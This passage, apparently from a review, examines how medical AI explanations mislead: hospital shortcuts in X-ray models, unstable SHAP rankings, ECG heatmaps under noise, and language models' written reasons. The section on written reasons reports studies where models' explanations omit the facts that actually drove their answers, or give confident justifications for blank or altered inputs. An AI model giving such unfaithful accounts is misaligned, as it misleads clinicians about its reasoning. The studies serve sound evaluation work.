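When images come from a different hospital or scanner, or contain different artefacts, an explanation can mislead because the method compares the patient's image with unsuitable ones. It can also mislead because the model has learned a shortcut. The heatmap may highlight that shortcut, miss it, or spread it across the whole image.

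### Comparing patients with the wrong hospital

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both compare a patient's image with a baseline or background. Suppose a model adds up contributions from different parts of an X-ray, and its risk score includes 0.4 times the border's brightness, which is measured from 0 to 1. The border's brightness averages 0.2 at the training hospital and is 0.5 for every patient at a new hospital. If the training hospital's images are the background, the border gets a SHAP score of 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.2), or 0.12, for every patient at the new hospital. This score is faithful to the model, because the border did raise the risk score.

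If the developer then updates the background to the new hospital's images, the border's SHAP score falls to zero and the heatmaps look clean, but every patient's risk score is still 0.12 too high. The update has removed the only visible sign of the problem. A developer would need to run both backgrounds, because the local one is better for explaining why patients' risks differ and the original is better for detecting a shift.

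DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, checked how much the background mattered. They used Expected Gradients, which extends Integrated Gradients by averaging over many starting images:

$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $D$ is the background set, and $\alpha$ is a random position on the path from a background image $x'$ to the patient's image $x$. The heatmaps for several X-rays looked similar whether $D$ came from the training data or from an outside dataset, so the choice of background probably doesn't explain why the heatmaps marked odd places.

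### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

A model can score well by recognising the hospital instead of the disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). The table gives the AUC of three networks on X-rays that were not used to train them.

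| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

When Zech and colleagues pooled the test X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, the network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931, much higher than on either hospital's X-rays alone. AUC is the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia scores higher than a random one without it. About 91% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others came from NIH, so the researchers got an AUC of 0.861 just by ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one.

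Another network identified the hospital correctly for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. To test whether pneumonia models exploit differences between hospitals, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network did better on its own test set but not in Indiana. This experiment is stronger evidence than the table, because the hospitals in the table differ in many other ways. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its AUCs are imprecise.

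For 100 NIH X-rays, Zech and colleagues divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid and calculated how strongly each cell indicated NIH to the network that identified hospitals. So many cells indicated NIH that the researchers had to subtract the average to pick out influential details, such as the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. A standard heatmap of such a shortcut might colour most of the image. Because the maps came from the network that identified hospitals, they can't prove that the pneumonia networks used the same details.

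### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

The COVID-19 models that DeGrave and colleagues studied had an even easier shortcut. The researchers copied a common way of building training data early in the pandemic, taking 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from scientific publications and websites, and X-rays without COVID-19 from an NIH collection of 112,120. Any consistent difference between the two sources was then a perfect predictor of the diagnosis.

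The researchers report that networks trained on these images lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images, where both groups came from the same region, also did well on their own test set and badly on the other dataset. Simpler networks had a similar gap. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

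The heatmaps sometimes marked the lungs, but they often marked the letters showing left or right, the image edges or the outline of the heart. On one X-ray from a COVID-19 patient, the only marked region was the diaphragm. The heatmaps were a useful warning, but they couldn't prove that the network relied on the letters, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without.

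The swap divided the first X-ray's odds of COVID-19 by about 280 (a fall of 5.63 in log-odds) and multiplied the second's by about a million (a rise of 13.85). As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the first X-ray's odds more than the letter did, and only four raised the second's more. These figures come from a single pair of X-rays, and even a millionfold rise need not change a diagnosis if the original odds were tiny. But the test is much better evidence that the network used the letters than the heatmap is.

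The shoulders of patients with COVID-19 tended to appear at the upper border of the image. When the researchers made another edit, moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners, the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold. The heatmap marked the shoulders only after the move, so the original heatmap did not show that their position mattered.

A heatmap can also miss a shortcut when the patient has real signs of disease. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two values, one for shadowing in the lung and one for a hospital's side letter. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros attributes the whole output to the lung if these values are 0.6 and 0.5, but to the letter if they are 0.1 and 0.5. A radiologist who reviewed only sick patients with correct diagnoses might never see the letter highlighted.

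DeGrave and colleagues also trained image-generating networks to make X-rays of patients without COVID-19 look like those of patients with it, and vice versa. The redrawing changed the lung shading, which could be a real sign of disease, but it often changed letters and borders too. The networks trained to detect COVID-19 reliably changed their diagnosis for these images. Redrawing can reveal differences that a heatmap misses, but it changes many things at once, so researchers still need to edit one feature at a time to learn which ones a network uses.

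Testing at another hospital won't reveal every shortcut. Networks can recognise a patient's sex, or the direction of the X-ray beam, at hospitals they were not trained on. If either is related to COVID-19 at both the training and test hospitals, a model that relies on it can pass the outside test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. This is plausible, but they inferred it from several results rather than measuring it directly.

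They recommend requiring explainable AI before clinical use. Their heatmaps suggested what to test, but their most convincing evidence came from editing the images.

### Shortcuts with no location

Some shortcuts affect the whole image, so a heatmap can't mark them in a particular place. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports that image sharpness and contrast differed between patients with and without COVID-19 in COVIDx, a widely available collection of chest X-rays. Networks designed to detect these differences found none in three other collections compiled by medical professionals. That is encouraging, but a detector for sharpness won't find a problem with the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray.

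A heatmap can look right even when the data are biased. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used one network to outline the lungs and a second to make the diagnosis. The heatmaps matched areas that radiologists considered important for COVID-19, but Bassi and Attux still found signs of bias in the dataset. Outlining the lungs first makes it easier for a heatmap to highlight the right area. It can also remove letters and borders, but the lungs keep the sharpness and contrast of the original image.

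Age and sex have no single location on an X-ray either. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of both without a heatmap. They trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs, then used an image generator to redraw each test X-ray as if the patient were a man or a woman at eight ages. When they trained the network on one large collection and tested it on another, its diagnosis changed for 14.3% of the redrawn images. The generator may have caused some of these changes by accidentally altering the fluid.

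To check their method, the researchers deliberately biased the network by adding 1 to the log-odds for every woman. Its average error hardly changed on the original images, from 0.444 to 0.443, but rose from 0.594 to 0.771 on the redrawn ones. Testing on redrawn images can therefore expose a bias that an ordinary accuracy test would miss, though it doesn't explain any one patient's diagnosis.

Developers can try to disrupt shortcuts by adding noise to the training images. In *Noise Injection*, Mai and Hall (2025) did this with a network trained on only 509 X-rays to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonias. Its AUC rose from 0.827 to 0.879 at outside hospitals, but fell from 0.886 to 0.858 on images from the sources used in training. A large gap between internal and outside performance remained when the two groups of training images came from unrelated hospital networks. Mai and Hall measured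 only predictions, so it isn't clear whether the noise also improved the network's explanations.

### Accurate predictions from patterns no one can read

A network can also get its accuracy from faint patterns that people can't interpret. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, call these patterns nonrobust features, because tiny deliberate changes to an image can make them indicate a different diagnosis.

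To isolate the patterns, the researchers first trained a network normally. They then changed each training image by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, so that the network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and labelled the image with that class. To a specialist, the result would look like the original images with random labels, because only the faint patterns matched the labels.

A new network trained on these images learned something useful, since it scored above chance on ordinary test images. Its balanced accuracy was 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%.

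Nonrobust features help in normal conditions but often reduce accuracy when the images change. On the tissue slides, a network trained on ordinary images had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, compared with 76.1% for one trained to ignore nonrobust features. On artificially corrupted slides, the ordinary network fell to 24.9% and the other to 45.8%. For pneumonia, however, ignoring these features gave no advantage on corrupted X-rays.

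Judging a model by how tidy its heatmap looks can be misleading. For a CT image of a kidney, the ordinary network's gradient heatmap looked almost like noise. Grad-CAM, which smooths a coarse grid, might produce a much neater heatmap for the same network. But a doctor couldn't tell from a neat patch over the kidney whether the network had responded to the kidney's shape or to a faint texture inside it, and would probably assume it was the shape.

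Mouton and colleagues used images of only 32 × 32 pixels and did not test images from different hospitals. Their experiment also doesn't show that the patterns are medically meaningless. Some could be real signs of disease that people haven't learned to see, while others could come from the scanner, and a heatmap can't show which are which.

### Adding a date or a hospital logo

A hospital's software may put a date or logo on every image, a simple change with no medical meaning. *ConceptSMILE* tested the effect of dates and logos on 40 retinal photographs, 10 from each of four collections. Like LIME, the method blacks out different combinations of about seven patches and records how a model's score for a feature changes. The patches that affect the score most form the explanation.

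For MedSAM's outlines of the optic disc, the explanations before and after the researchers added a date overlapped by 0.96 to 0.98 on all four collections. When they added a logo of the UK's National Health Service instead, the overlap was 0.99 on the APTOS collection, 0.98 and 0.91 on two others, and only 0.45 on IDRiD. A developer who left out IDRiD would have seen no overlap below 0.91 and could have concluded that the explanations were stable.

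An overlap of 0.45 may be no better than chance. Many of the study's scores are 0.25, 0.43, 0.67 or 1.00, the overlaps between two sets of five patches that share two, three, four or five patches. If each explanation is a set of five patches, two sets chosen at random from seven or eight patches would overlap by about 0.5 on average. The explanations for IDRiD were also poor before anyone added a logo, ranking patches containing the optic disc above other patches less often than guessing would.

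In another test, the researchers varied the contrast of a single photograph and covered up to 3% of the retina's width to imitate a blink. The formula that ConceptSMILE fits to the model's responses usually still worked for lesions and blood vessels, but for the optic disc it sometimes predicted the responses less well than their average did. None of these tests involved a diagnosis, so they can't show whether a logo would change an explanation while the diagnosis stayed the same.

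### Removing and inserting lung nodules

The model Sybil predicts a person's risk of lung cancer over six years from one CT scan. In *Auditing Sybil*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) looked for faults in the model by using an image generator to replace nodules (small growths in the lung) with healthy tissue. For a scan with five nodules, they made 32 versions, one for each combination of nodules kept or removed. They ran Sybil on each version and calculated Shapley values for the nodules and for pairs of them.

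The replacements need to be realistic, because cruder ones made the attributions unstable. Two radiologists tried to tell real healthy tissue from filled-in tissue in 40 small blocks and were right 57% of the time, which is statistically no different from guessing. The test was small, so it doesn't rule out subtle traces that a network could detect.

Sybil often behaved sensibly. In one scan, for example, most of the predicted risk came from a large, dense nodule that a radiologist would find suspicious. But on another patient's scan, it correctly predicted a high risk of cancer even though nearly all of that risk came from outside the malignant nodules.

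The researchers also used Sybil's attention maps to choose other regions to replace. In a patient without cancer, two of these regions were heart-monitoring electrodes outside the body, which together accounted for half of the predicted risk. Sybil may have learned to associate electrodes with serious illness. In another scan, the maps marked the patient's chin, which lowered the predicted risk. An attention map alone wouldn't have shown whether the chin raised or lowered it.

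Sobieski and colleagues consider shortcuts like the electrodes unacceptable in a deployed model. The individual cases don't show how many patients such shortcuts affect, but the researchers found a more general weakness in a larger experiment. They inserted 20 nodules into 12 scans, at about 900 positions for each combination of nodule and scan. Sybil responded less to malignant nodules near the edge of the lung, where the most common type of lung cancer usually grows. Distance from the edge alone explained only about 7% of the variation in Sybil's response, while distance and the choice of nodule together explained 46%. A heatmap would be a poor way to find this fault, because it tends to leave a region unmarked when the model doesn't respond to it.

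### Explanation quality on outside data

Zech and colleagues, DeGrave and colleagues, and Mai and Hall measured how much accuracy changed at outside hospitals. None of them scored explanations against expert outlines at both the original and the outside hospitals, so we can't tell from their results whether explanations get worse when a model is used at a new hospital. The pneumothorax study described earlier examined heatmaps on X-rays from a different source, but its main result came from only 18 cases.

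The Sybil audit comes closer, because Sobieski and colleagues repeated their analysis on 243 scans chosen to differ from the training data, with nodules that radiologists had carefully annotated. For most scans in this set and in a larger public collection, adding up the nodules' scores reproduced Sybil's output almost perfectly. The explanations were therefore still a good summary of how Sybil responded to the edited scans.

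Nodules contributed more to the predicted risk in the 243 scans than in the public collection, and more benign nodules had wrongly high scores. The 243 scans also included more severe cases, so the difference may come from the patients rather than the scanner or hospital. The radiologists had judged the nodule removals only on scans from the trial that supplied the generator's training data. The filled-in tissue might be less realistic on other scans, which would make the explanations less reliable.

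A more direct test would be to use one model and one heatmap method at two hospitals, with radiologists outlining the disease at both. Researchers would need to match the patients for severity and report correct and incorrect diagnoses separately. Otherwise, a fall in heatmap accuracy could be due to smaller lesions in the second hospital's patients, or to the model making more mistakes there.

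## Tests of ranked patient factors, signal explanations and written reasons

Most of the tests so far involved images, where a doctor can at least compare the marked region with the scan. A model that uses patient records usually shows a ranked list of factors, and a doctor in a hurry may read only the top line. A small shift in the scores then matters a lot if it changes which factor comes first.

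### How the top factor can change for one patient

Suppose a model predicts the risk of death from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses the patient's breathing rate and the level of lactate in the blood, which often rises when tissues get too little oxygen. Its output, in log-odds, is

$$-1.5+0.30\,(\text{lactate}-2)+0.07\,(\text{breaths per minute}-20)$$

The background patients average a lactate of 2 mmol/L and 20 breaths per minute. Because this formula only adds up its terms, each SHAP score is the factor's weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the background average. The table shows one patient's results under three changes.

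| Situation | Predicted risk | Lactate score | Breathing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First measurements (lactate 4.0, 28 breaths) | 41.6% | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Second measurements (lactate 3.8, 29 breaths) | 41.8% | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Lactate missing, software estimates 3.7 | 39.4% | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| First measurements, background of sepsis patients (averages 3.0 and 22) | 41.6% | 0.30 | 0.42 |

Lactate is the top factor in the first row and breathing rate in the other three, but the risk never moves by more than about two percentage points.

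The second row involves only measurement error. A nurse who counts breaths for 15 seconds and multiplies by four can record only multiples of four, so a difference of one breath per minute is not meaningful. If the typical error is 0.2 mmol/L for lactate and 1.5 breaths per minute for breathing rate, breathing rate would rank first in about 37% of repeat measurements.

In the third row, lactate appears on the list as a reason although nobody measured it. Simpler software might fill in the missing value with the average, 2. Lactate would then score zero and drop off the list, but the risk would also fall to 28%, which might prompt someone to recheck the record.

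The last row uses the same patient, measurements and model. Both rankings are correct, because one explains why the patient's risk is higher than the first group's and the other why it is higher than other sepsis patients'. If a list doesn't name its comparison group, the doctor has to guess which one was used.

Related laboratory tests can also make the ranking unstable. *Machine learning algorithm to predict mortality in critically ill patients*, a study of sepsis patients with kidney injury, lists both INR and PTT among its model's 20 most important factors. Both tests measure how long blood takes to clot. Suppose poor clotting adds 0.70 to the log-odds for the patient in the table. A model that relies only on INR ranks it as the top factor, but a retrained version that relies equally on both tests gives each a score of 0.35, which puts both below lactate and breathing rate. The predicted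 risk stays the same as long as the two tests rise together. Developers could avoid this change in ranking by adding the scores of related tests and showing the total on one line.

The real model's top four factors were the SOFA score, respiratory rate, the SAPS II score and age. SOFA and SAPS II both summarize how ill a patient is. SAPS II includes age in its calculation, so the influence of age is split between two of the four factors.

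### Instability measured on patient records

*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) measured how much SHAP values fluctuate with the background sample, using intensive care records from the public database MIMIC-III. The summed variance of the values for age fell from 153.31 with 100 background patients to 11.21 with 1,000, so the typical fluctuation was about 3.7 times smaller. For lactate, it was about 2.7 times smaller. Sampling theory predicts a factor of about 3.2 for ten times as many patients, so most of this fluctuation is probably ordinary sampling error, which a developer can reduce by using a larger sample. The developer would still have to decide whether to draw that sample from all intensive care patients or only those with sepsis.

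Some factors have less certain scores than others. *Probabilistic Shapley Value Modeling and Inference* (2024) estimates a range instead of a single value for each score, and applies this to 21 clinical measurements that predict death in intensive care. Arterial blood pressure and bilirubin were strong predictors with fairly certain contributions. The contributions of blood glucose and inhaled oxygen concentration were much less certain. An ordinary ranked list would not show this difference in certainty.

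*DynSHAP* (2026) comes closest to a noise experiment on clinical records. It explains models that update a patient's predicted survival as new measurements arrive. The researchers added random noise to the inputs and calculated relative input stability, the proportional change in the explanation divided by the proportional change in the input. They used one synthetic dataset and two clinical ones, PBC (a liver disease) and MS (multiple sclerosis).

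On the MS data, the logarithm of this ratio was 3.49. If that is a natural logarithm, the explanations changed about 33 times as much as the inputs did. The researchers write that the literature considers values in this range stable, which is hard to accept. But the ratio can overstate how much the ranked list changes, because a factor with a score near zero can double without changing the ranking. The researchers suspect that the MS model was overfitted and that its predictions also changed a lot under noise. If so, the instability would come at least partly from the model, and a doctor might notice the risk score changing.

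*DynSHAP* also shows a conflict between realism and stability. When SHAP fills in unknown factors with values from other patients, it can produce impossible combinations, such as a lower (diastolic) blood pressure above the upper (systolic) one. Another version predicts the unknown values from the known ones. On the PBC data, this version was less stable, with log values about three times as high, possibly because the predictions add their own errors.

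Evidence from outside medicine is easier to find, though it is harder to apply to hospital models. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) tested SHAP on restaurant and business reviews. Repeated runs on the same text, with 25 to 200 samples per run, had an average rank correlation of only 0.16. These rankings covered every word in a review. Most hospital models have far fewer items to rank, so their rankings should be more consistent. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), SHAP gave the most stable rankings of the methods tested. A review of *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* suggests that LIME's variation between runs on identical inputs may partly explain why researchers in that field use SHAP more.

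In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) add noise to records in a more realistic way. They make copies of each record in which every numerical value is moved about 5% of the way towards the value in a typical similar record, discard any copy that receives a different prediction, and average the rank correlations between the explanations. Explanations of nearest-neighbour models, which classify a case by its most similar past cases, were the least stable on average. The data covered income, bank marketing, credit and wine, plus one cancer dataset with 50 test cases, so the ranking of the models may not hold for hospital records, though the method would work on them.

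### When SHAP and LIME give different lists

Switching explanation methods could also change a hospital's list of ranked factors. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* used 353,680 records to compare rankings from SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. Permutation importance measures how much accuracy falls when one factor's values are shuffled among patients, whereas SHAP and LIME both explain individual predictions. The highest rank correlation between any two methods was 0.11, so the rankings were almost unrelated, even those from SHAP and LIME.

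Agreement was better in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, which compared the top five factors from SHAP with the top five from LIME for each of five models. The two lists shared an average of 4.0 factors for a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) but only 2.5 for logistic regression. If the models had about a dozen factors to choose from, two random lists of five would share about two, so 2.5 would be barely better than chance. *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, which used eye-movement signals to classify where people looked rather than to diagnose them, reports rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.83 for three models and 0.24 for a single decision tree.

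The top factor may be more reliable than the rest of the list. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (2022) describes a comparison on lung cancer survival in which every method ranked the same factor first. SHAP ranked spread to nearby lymph nodes second, while LIME ranked tumour behaviour second. Small errors can't change which factor ranks first when one scores far above the others, but the sepsis patient's top two scores differed by only 0.04, so a small error could swap them.

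The ranked list of factors can differ between hospitals without the explanation being at fault. The survey also describes a project that compared explanations of a kidney injury model between hospitals to judge whether the model would transfer. If creatinine matters to the model at one hospital but hardly at all at another, the patients or the laboratory practice may differ, which developers would want to know before installing the model.

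### Heart and brain signals

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Each beat has a small P wave, a tall spike called the QRS complex, and a T wave. Explanations of a model's diagnosis usually colour the parts of the trace that contributed to it. For example, *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* uses LIME and Grad-CAM to mark the influential time windows and leads (the standard views that the electrodes provide).

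Breathing makes the whole trace drift slowly up and down. This drift, called baseline wander, can change a model's explanation without changing its output. Suppose a simple spike detector multiplies three successive points by −1, 2 and −1 and adds the results. For a spike with values 0, 1, 0, the output is 2. Input × Gradient, which multiplies each value by its weight, gives scores of 0, 2, 0, so all the credit goes to the spike. If drift lowers the trace by 0.5, the values become −0.5, 0.5, −0.5. The output is still 2, but the scores become 0.5, 1, 0.5, so half the credit has moved to the flat parts on either side. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives the same scores as Input × Gradient in both cases, while the plain gradient doesn't change.

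Loose electrodes can cause a similar error. If a lead disconnects and records only zeros, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives it a score of zero, even if the flat line changed the diagnosis.

ECG models seem to tolerate drift well. In a test on 5,374 heartbeats in *DeepArrhythmia* (2026), severe baseline wander lowered the micro-averaged F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.848 to 0.843. *TRACE* (2026) simulates baseline wander, electrode noise and disconnected leads, and *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological ECG noise* (2021) covers baseline wander, electrode movement and other motion. All three tested predictions, not explanations. *TRACE* adds baseline wander after the step that would normally filter it out, so its test shows what happens when that filter is missing or fails. With a working filter, the problem in the example would mostly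 disappear.

A review of *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* claims that background noise or slight movement of a lead can drastically shift an ECG heatmap without changing the prediction. This illustrates what could happen, but the review gives no measurement to support it.

*Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* found that Grad-CAM heatmaps stayed fairly stable under noise. Adding random noise with a tenth of the signal's power lowered the share of importance on the QRS complex from 61.4% to 58.9%, and the model's accuracy stayed above 96% in all the noise tests.

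This is good evidence that moderate random noise doesn't always ruin an ECG heatmap. But the QRS complex is the part of the beat that is hardest for noise to hide. In *DeepArrhythmia*, the strongest random noise obscured the P and T waves but left the QRS complex visible. Cardiologists diagnose atrial fibrillation partly from missing P waves, so a stable share for the QRS complex is weak evidence that the heatmap still marks the right place for that diagnosis. Random noise also affects each point separately, unlike drift, which moves many neighbouring points in the same direction.

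*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) used only heartbeats that the model had classified correctly with a probability above 90%, so that a weak classifier's errors would not be blamed on the explanation method. This probably excluded many noisy traces. According to *ECG-XPLAIM*, Salih and colleagues reviewed cardiology studies and found that 43% did not assess the quality of their explanations and only 11% involved clinicians.

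Brain recordings (EEG) are noisier still, because eye blinks and muscle activity produce signals that overlap with the brain's own. Software often removes these artefacts first, and *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) argues that researchers should check explanations of that software for fidelity and stability as well. If the software removes part of a real brain signal, a later heatmap can't mark that part.

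*EEG-Xplain* (2026) tested fidelity on large EEG models without adding noise. It ranked segments of recordings with epilepsy-like discharges by attribution score and compared that ranking with one based on how much the model's confidence dropped for each segment. GradientSHAP, a version of SHAP that uses gradients, had a positive rank correlation for every model. LIME and occlusion (covering one segment at a time) had positive correlations for some models and negative ones for others. A negative correlation means that the segments the method ranked highest tended to matter least. The samples were tiny, with only five for one model, so the results justify testing more recordings but not ranking the methods.

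### Written reasons and the facts they omit

A language model writes a reason the way it writes any other text, by repeatedly selecting a likely next word, so the reason may not describe how the model computed its answer. Researchers test whether it does by changing something and seeing what happens to the answer and the reason.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compared the facts that influenced a model's answers with the facts that its explanations mentioned. They used 30 questions from medical licensing exams, each describing a patient. A second language model rewrote each question with one fact removed, such as the vital signs, and the researchers collected 50 responses to each version. They defined the effect of a fact as

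$$D_{KL}\big(P(Y\mid x')\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big)$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $x$ is the original question and $x'$ is the question without the fact. The effect is zero if removing the fact leaves the probabilities of all the answers unchanged. Faithfulness is then the correlation, over the facts in a question, between each fact's effect and how often the explanations cite it as a reason.

Faithfulness averaged 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few questions, and the 90% interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs from 0.01 to 0.59. Newer models have replaced all three, so the kind of error matters more than the scores.

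One question described a 19-year-old woman with signs of an eating disorder who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Removing her mental status on arrival ("alert and oriented") had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, at 0.32, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A doctor reading these explanations would have been misled about which finding mattered most to the model. The question is weaker evidence against GPT-4o, because the three facts reported for that model had effects of only 0.02 to 0.04, and a correlation over such small effects may be mostly noise.

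Models can also give a convincing reason for an answer that ought to be uncertain. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) replaced the treatment in medical questions and evidence with something else, sometimes a toxic substance. The models' answers hardly changed. In some of the toxic cases, the models gave a definite answer with a plausible-sounding explanation instead of expressing uncertainty. Following the supplied evidence may be what a user asked for. But the evidence had concentrated the probability on a single answer before the models generated any text, which suggests that the explanation played little part in the choice.

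### Changing the order, the wording or the image

Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, tested four models on brain MRI scans from 90 patients. Half had glioblastoma, a tumour that starts in the brain, and half had a tumour that had spread there from elsewhere. Each model received the scan as a series of slices and had to give a diagnosis and list the slices that showed the tumour. The researchers then made changes that don't affect the medical evidence: they reversed the order of the slices, reworded the instructions, or swapped the order of the two diagnoses in the instructions.

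The table gives the percentage of patients whose diagnosis changed. T1 scans used a contrast agent, and T2 scans show water in the tissue.

| Model | Slices reversed, T1 | Slices reversed, T2 | Diagnoses swapped, T1 | Diagnoses swapped, T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6 | 14.4 | 5.6 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1 | 21.1 | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.8 | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| MedGemma-27B | 23.9 | 48.9 | 59.1 | 67.8 |

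The models could choose either of the two diagnoses or answer "unsure", so random answers would change in 66.7% of cases. MedGemma, the only one of the four models trained specially for medicine, was no more consistent than random answering on T2 scans when the two diagnoses swapped places.

The models listed much the same slices as evidence even when their diagnosis changed. Khoramfar and colleagues conclude that finding the tumour and naming it are largely separate in these models, and that accurate-looking evidence can hide an unstable decision. The list may still faithfully show which slices a model used, because both diagnoses depend on the same tumour and the model could interpret the same slices differently each time. But a doctor can't learn from the list why the model chose one diagnosis over the other, or infer from a stable list that the diagnosis is stable.

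Some details did change when the researchers reversed the order of the slices. GPT-5.4 then reported the tumour on the other side of the brain in 20.5% of T2 cases. When they removed every slice with visible tumour or swelling, MedGemma still gave a definite diagnosis for 76.1% of T1 scans and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 58.9%.

Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, asked four smaller models to rate breast density or assign a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale radiologists use to report mammograms. The models also had to give a confidence score and a one-sentence reason. Rewording the question changed 5% to 22% of BI-RADS answers, depending on the model. Another test shuffled the answer options and added new ones such as "Not Assessable", which changed 40% to 99% of answers across the two tasks. The model that changed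 99% of its answers mostly switched to one of the new options or to "None of the above", so the shuffling was not the only cause.

Nam and colleagues replaced the mammogram with an unrelated photograph or a grey rectangle, or left it out, so that the correct answer was "None of the above". InternVL3 gave that answer to 91% of BI-RADS questions, up from 14% with real mammograms. The small version of MedGemma never gave it and continued to assign BI-RADS categories, with an average confidence of about 95 out of 100.

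The researchers' count doesn't fully support their description of the answers and written reasons as largely coherent, because it treats the two as agreeing whenever both are wrong. For example, if the true category were 0, an answer of category 2 with a reason that describes category 1 would count as agreement. Both were wrong in 56% to 92% of cases on BI-RADS questions, so the count could hide a lot of disagreement. None of the four models did better on BI-RADS than a program that always chose the most common category, and few hospitals would use such models.

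A model can give a correct answer with a reason that contradicts it. For one mammogram, the correct category was 0, which means the patient needs more images. InternVL3 answered 0 but described the breast as normal, which is category 1. MedGemma also described the breast as normal and answered 1. In an accuracy test, InternVL3 would be marked correct and MedGemma incorrect, even though only MedGemma's answer followed from its reason.

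### When the answer depends on the written reason

Written reasons can also be informative. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues (2026) changed one medical detail in a model's own reasoning and checked whether the answer changed to match. For example, if they changed "the heart is enlarged" to "the heart is not enlarged", they would check whether the answer went from "yes" to "no". They tested LLaVA-Med and the small MedGemma on 1,000 questions each about X-rays, CT and MRI scans. Their main results are based on questions with a fixed set of answers, mostly yes or no.

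Inserting the edited reasoning as if the model had just generated it changed the answer to match the edit in 73.5% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. Paraphrases with no medical change altered only 3.3% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 0.5% of MedGemma's, so the models were responding to the medical content and not just to different wording.

The result depended heavily on how the researchers presented the text. When they supplied the same edited reasoning as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med followed it in only 33.3% of cases. The rate was 16.0% when they labelled the text as the model's own earlier finding and left out the instruction to trust it. A researcher who used only one set-up could have concluded that LLaVA-Med's reasoning strongly influenced its answers or that it had little effect, depending on the set-up.

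The models were worst at following changes between left and right. LLaVA-Med's answer matched the edited side in 17.2% of cases and MedGemma's in 47.4%, compared with 86.0% and 74.3% when the edit changed whether a finding was present. The left-right figures come from only 29 and 38 questions, but a surgeon who relied on the stated side could operate on the wrong one.

Bhowal and colleagues' experiment shows that the model's answer depends on its written reasoning, but that reasoning could still be a poor account of what the model took from the image. Their conclusion that a person who checks the reasoning is checking what produced the answer therefore goes a little too far. LLaVA-Med also normally produces a short sentence instead of reasoning followed by an answer, so the set-up that gave 73.5% isn't how the model usually works.

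This dependence also means that a mistake in the reasoning can carry over to the answer. When the researchers supplied the edited text as evidence, MedGemma abandoned 172 of its 374 correct answers. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) found that asking models to reason before answering often lowered their accuracy on medical images, although better descriptions of the image helped. Developers may therefore have to choose between generating reasons before the answer, when they can improve or worsen it, and generating them afterwards, when they can't influence it.

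### Why fluent text gives less warning

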